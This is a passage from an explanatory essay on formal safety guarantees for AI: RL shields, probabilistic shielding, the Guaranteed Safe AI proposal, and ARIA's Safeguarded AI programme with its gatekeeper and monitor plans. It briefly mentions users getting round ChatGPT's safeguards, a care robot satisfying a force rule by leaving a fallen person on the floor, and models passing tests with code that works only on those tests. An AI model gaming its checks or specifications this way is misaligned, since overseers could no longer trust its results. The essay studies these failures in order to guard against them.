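The agent learned faster because it could learn about several actions in one step. In these tests it could rank up to three actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one. If all three were unsafe, the shield substituted a safe action, and the agent learned something about all four.

On the smaller grid, Alshiekh and colleagues also trained an agent with large penalties for unsafe actions instead of a shield, and it never reached the maximum reward. Penalties also let an agent trade safety against reward, which is why Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it.

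The tests favoured shields in two ways. Both grid shields used an exact model of the grid. In Seaquest, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, so it couldn't misperceive them. Outside a simulator, a shield often has to rely on a trained network to recognise a pedestrian, and a reasoning shortcut in that network would undermine the shield.

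A shield's guarantee also holds only where its model is correct. The model treats an inflow of 3 litres a second into the tank as impossible, for example, though it could happen if the model is wrong. The method ignores such cases by design when it computes the safe set, because no agent can prepare for every error in a model. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach, and consider it unavoidable.

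### When an action is only probably safe

If the robot's wheels can slip, almost every move carries some chance of a crash. A shield that demanded certainty would forbid them all. Probabilistic shields instead set a limit on risk. Let *r*(*s*) be the lowest achievable probability of ever crashing from situation *s*. It is 1 after a crash, and otherwise

$$r(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,r(s')$$

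where *P* is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s'*. Suppose a shortcut leads with probability 0.9 to a place where the lowest risk is 1%, and with probability 0.1 to a place where it is 30%. The total is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 3.9%, so a limit of 5% allows the shortcut and a limit of 3% forbids it.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a shield from repeated calculations of this kind. The paper proves that the agent stays within the limit throughout training and use, and that no safe policy does better than the best one the shield allows. But the calculation requires the probabilities that matter for safety, which designers rarely know.

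Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each unknown probability with a range estimated from samples and then plan for the worst case. Two slips in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so a shield with a 5% limit might forbid the move. After 200 slips in 10,000 trials, the upper end falls to about 2.3%, and the shield can allow the move. In their experiments, the agents remained safe and earned more reward as the number of samples grew. The guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty, and collecting samples in real trials can involve real slips.

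Other methods do not use a model. *ProSh* (2025) trains a network, called a backup critic, to estimate risk. Its formal guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is, and its theory covers only environments in which each action has one possible result.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) address the problem of looking too few steps ahead, which would have sent the robot into the dead end. Their shield evaluates whole manoeuvres instead of single moves. It estimates the probability that a manoeuvre will finish safely, and is trained using only one-step safety judgements. On navigation tasks in LogiCity, a simulated city, training was considerably safer than with a shield that evaluated each step, and the agent did equally well at its tasks. A learned estimate takes less computation than solving a game with billions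 of states, but it can be wrong in situations unlike those in training.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose similar guarantees for much more capable systems. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. A guaranteed safe system in their sense has three parts besides the AI itself:

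- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its outputs one at a time.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence that an AI system is safe. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They also conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles. That is too optimistic, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of passing this test. But this strengthens their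 broader point, since even a million miles of driving establishes little about rare failures. The result also assumes that conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

Engineers have moved beyond trial and error before. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later reduced the collapse rate to below 0.4% per decade.

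The proposal ranks possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide *if* they worked:

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: models of causes and probabilities that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
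| Specification (0–7) | None | 4: a logical formula in which trained networks determine what some terms refer to | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof that people can read and check |

A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can report how much of the possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

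The scale for specifications includes some that are only partly formal. At level 2, a black-box model interprets a text in ordinary language. Level 3 uses hand-written formulas for a limited property, such as the rules for the robot and the water tank. Level 4 keeps the logic exact but lets networks learn concepts that are hard to define. It ranks higher than level 3 because it can cover more of what people care about, but in practice it could be less safe because its networks may have reasoning shortcuts.

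### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of the proposal object that the world is too complex and chaotic for a complete formal model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model needs to cover only what matters for the specification, and that it can include its own uncertainty. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

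$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε = 0.001% and a thousand steps, this is 99%. With ε = 0.1%, it is 37%. The guarantee can therefore account for an imperfect model, but it becomes weak over long periods unless the model is extremely accurate. Establishing ε also requires knowing how often the model is wrong in situations that nobody has observed yet.

People are especially hard to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of human behaviour could also be interpretable. They suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in all those cases, as the shield in the storeroom requires of the cart. Such a model is easy to trust but can make a system useless. For example, if the model allows any pedestrian to step off the pavement at any moment, a car can never drive past one at normal speed.

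They also argue that if an AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity, it must be able to plan reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This reply is weaker because a system can do great damage without predicting the details, as someone can start a forest fire without knowing where it will spread. Also, if the AI's accurate model consists of billions of network weights, people still can't audit it.

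Their last reply is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is correct and a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the written assumptions will be accurate enough for a useful proof.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its priorities but calls formal world models "challenging to construct". It also suggests extracting what a network has learned and turning it into verified code. Its example suggests that this may work for only some skills, because a physicist can usually program a rocket-steering algorithm but not the procedure by which they recognise their own mother.

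### Harm without a definition

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can also depend on countless facts about the person who follows it.

A designer can specify something measurable instead. For example, a rule could forbid a care robot from ever pressing on a person with a force above 50 newtons, but the robot could satisfy it by leaving a fallen person on the floor. Optimisation makes this problem worse, because a capable system finds cases where the measure differs from the designer's intention. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) mentions specifications that compare the result with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. That comparison wouldn't help here, because doing nothing also leaves the person on the floor.

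The reply is that many useful specifications don't mention harm in general. For example, a DNA synthesiser could refuse to make certain pathogens, and a computer could provably reject any login without the right credentials. When an AI translates a program from C into Rust, the specification can require the new program to behave the same as the old one and be free of certain security flaws. But the same list of applications includes a household robot whose specification is that no harm comes to humans, and the paper doesn't define that phrase for the robot.

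Dalrymple and colleagues add that most approaches to AI safety need some formal objective, so the problem isn't unique to theirs. This is only partly true, because a company can train a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers without defining harm. This training provides no guarantee, but it can improve behaviour in cases for which nobody could write a specification. AI systems could also help people write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two drafts conflict. This would make omissions easier to notice, though people would still have to decide which draft they want.

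### What a proof takes for granted

A correct proof can fail to protect a real system if one of its assumptions is false. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out. Dalrymple and colleagues propose verifying the hardware as well, starting with simple sensors and chips. They also want a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong and switches to a backup system. For example, a car on a motorway can't simply turn off its controller, so the backup system needs its own proof that it can bring the car to a safe stop.

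Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to guarantee safety. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells contain, which nobody can deduce from physical laws.

Narrow proofs can still be useful. HACMS, an American military research programme, put formally verified software, including an operating-system core called seL4, into real vehicles. According to Ammann, the verified components withstood sustained attacks by test teams, even on a crewed helicopter. The specification covered only the software's security, so it did not rule out other failures in flight.

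Producing such proofs used to take too much labour for large systems. Language models now write long Lean proofs, which reduces that labour. Ammann expects people's work to shift to auditing specifications and assumptions.

### What the British programme funded and dropped

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led it at first. In a 2024 funding notice, ARIA promised safety guarantees for AI like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would check other systems' outputs before they took effect, and to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through it.

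ARIA paid university teams to develop mathematical languages for world models and specifications. It also offered £14.2 million for software and human interfaces, and £3.4 million for research on how society should set and govern the specifications. It planned to give a further £18 million to a non-profit organisation that would develop the machine learning.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part. It had planned to pay up to five teams to write full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire the necessary skills without a dedicated project, and thought it more likely than not that he would have selected no team. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead.

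The programme then dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications, such as energy networks, and turned to cybersecurity. One reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was that developers had made high-risk AI openly available, contrary to the programme's original hypothesis. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI and will end in late 2027.

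Its practical results are still modest. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. ARIA doesn't seem to have announced any system in regular use with the guarantees it originally promised. In 2025, Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, which increasingly communicate over the open internet.

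By late 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to work in eight-week cycles, building security software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will attack each result. Combining proofs with attacks is sensible because attackers can find a missing assumption that no proof checker would detect.

### Who would adopt a safer but costlier design?

In an online discussion about whether AI safety researchers should work on neurosymbolic systems, one participant argued that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic design that is meaningfully safer than deep learning. Shields are a partial exception, because a network with a shield crashed less than the same network without one. But this worked for tasks with a short rule and a manageable model, and nobody has such a rule for a general assistant. A shield also works the same way whatever is inside the agent, so it is more an addition to deep learning than an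 alternative to it.

Others in the discussion asked who would use a safer design if someone found one. They thought a start-up with a promising design could probably find investors, but the harder part would be building general AI before much larger companies did so with current methods. A more realistic route might be to show that the design works and causes only a modest delay, then persuade a leading company to adopt it or buy the start-up. Regulation or a slowdown in the progress of current methods could also force the change.

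Dalrymple and colleagues expect the extra cost to fall with repeated use, because a company could reuse a specification and a verifier, whereas it has to repeat its tests for every new AI model. Reuse is plausible for the software that checks proofs but less so for world models, since a model of a power grid is of little use in a hospital, and both need updates as their surroundings change. Dalrymple and colleagues also want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to have to prove them safe, which would mean that no competitor could avoid the cost.

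ARIA's approach doesn't depend on such a law. It will release its tools openly, and Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use them to train their models. A model can sometimes pass ordinary software tests with code that works only on those tests, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Companies would therefore have a commercial reason to use the tools, though not necessarily to have a verifier check their own models' actions before they take effect.
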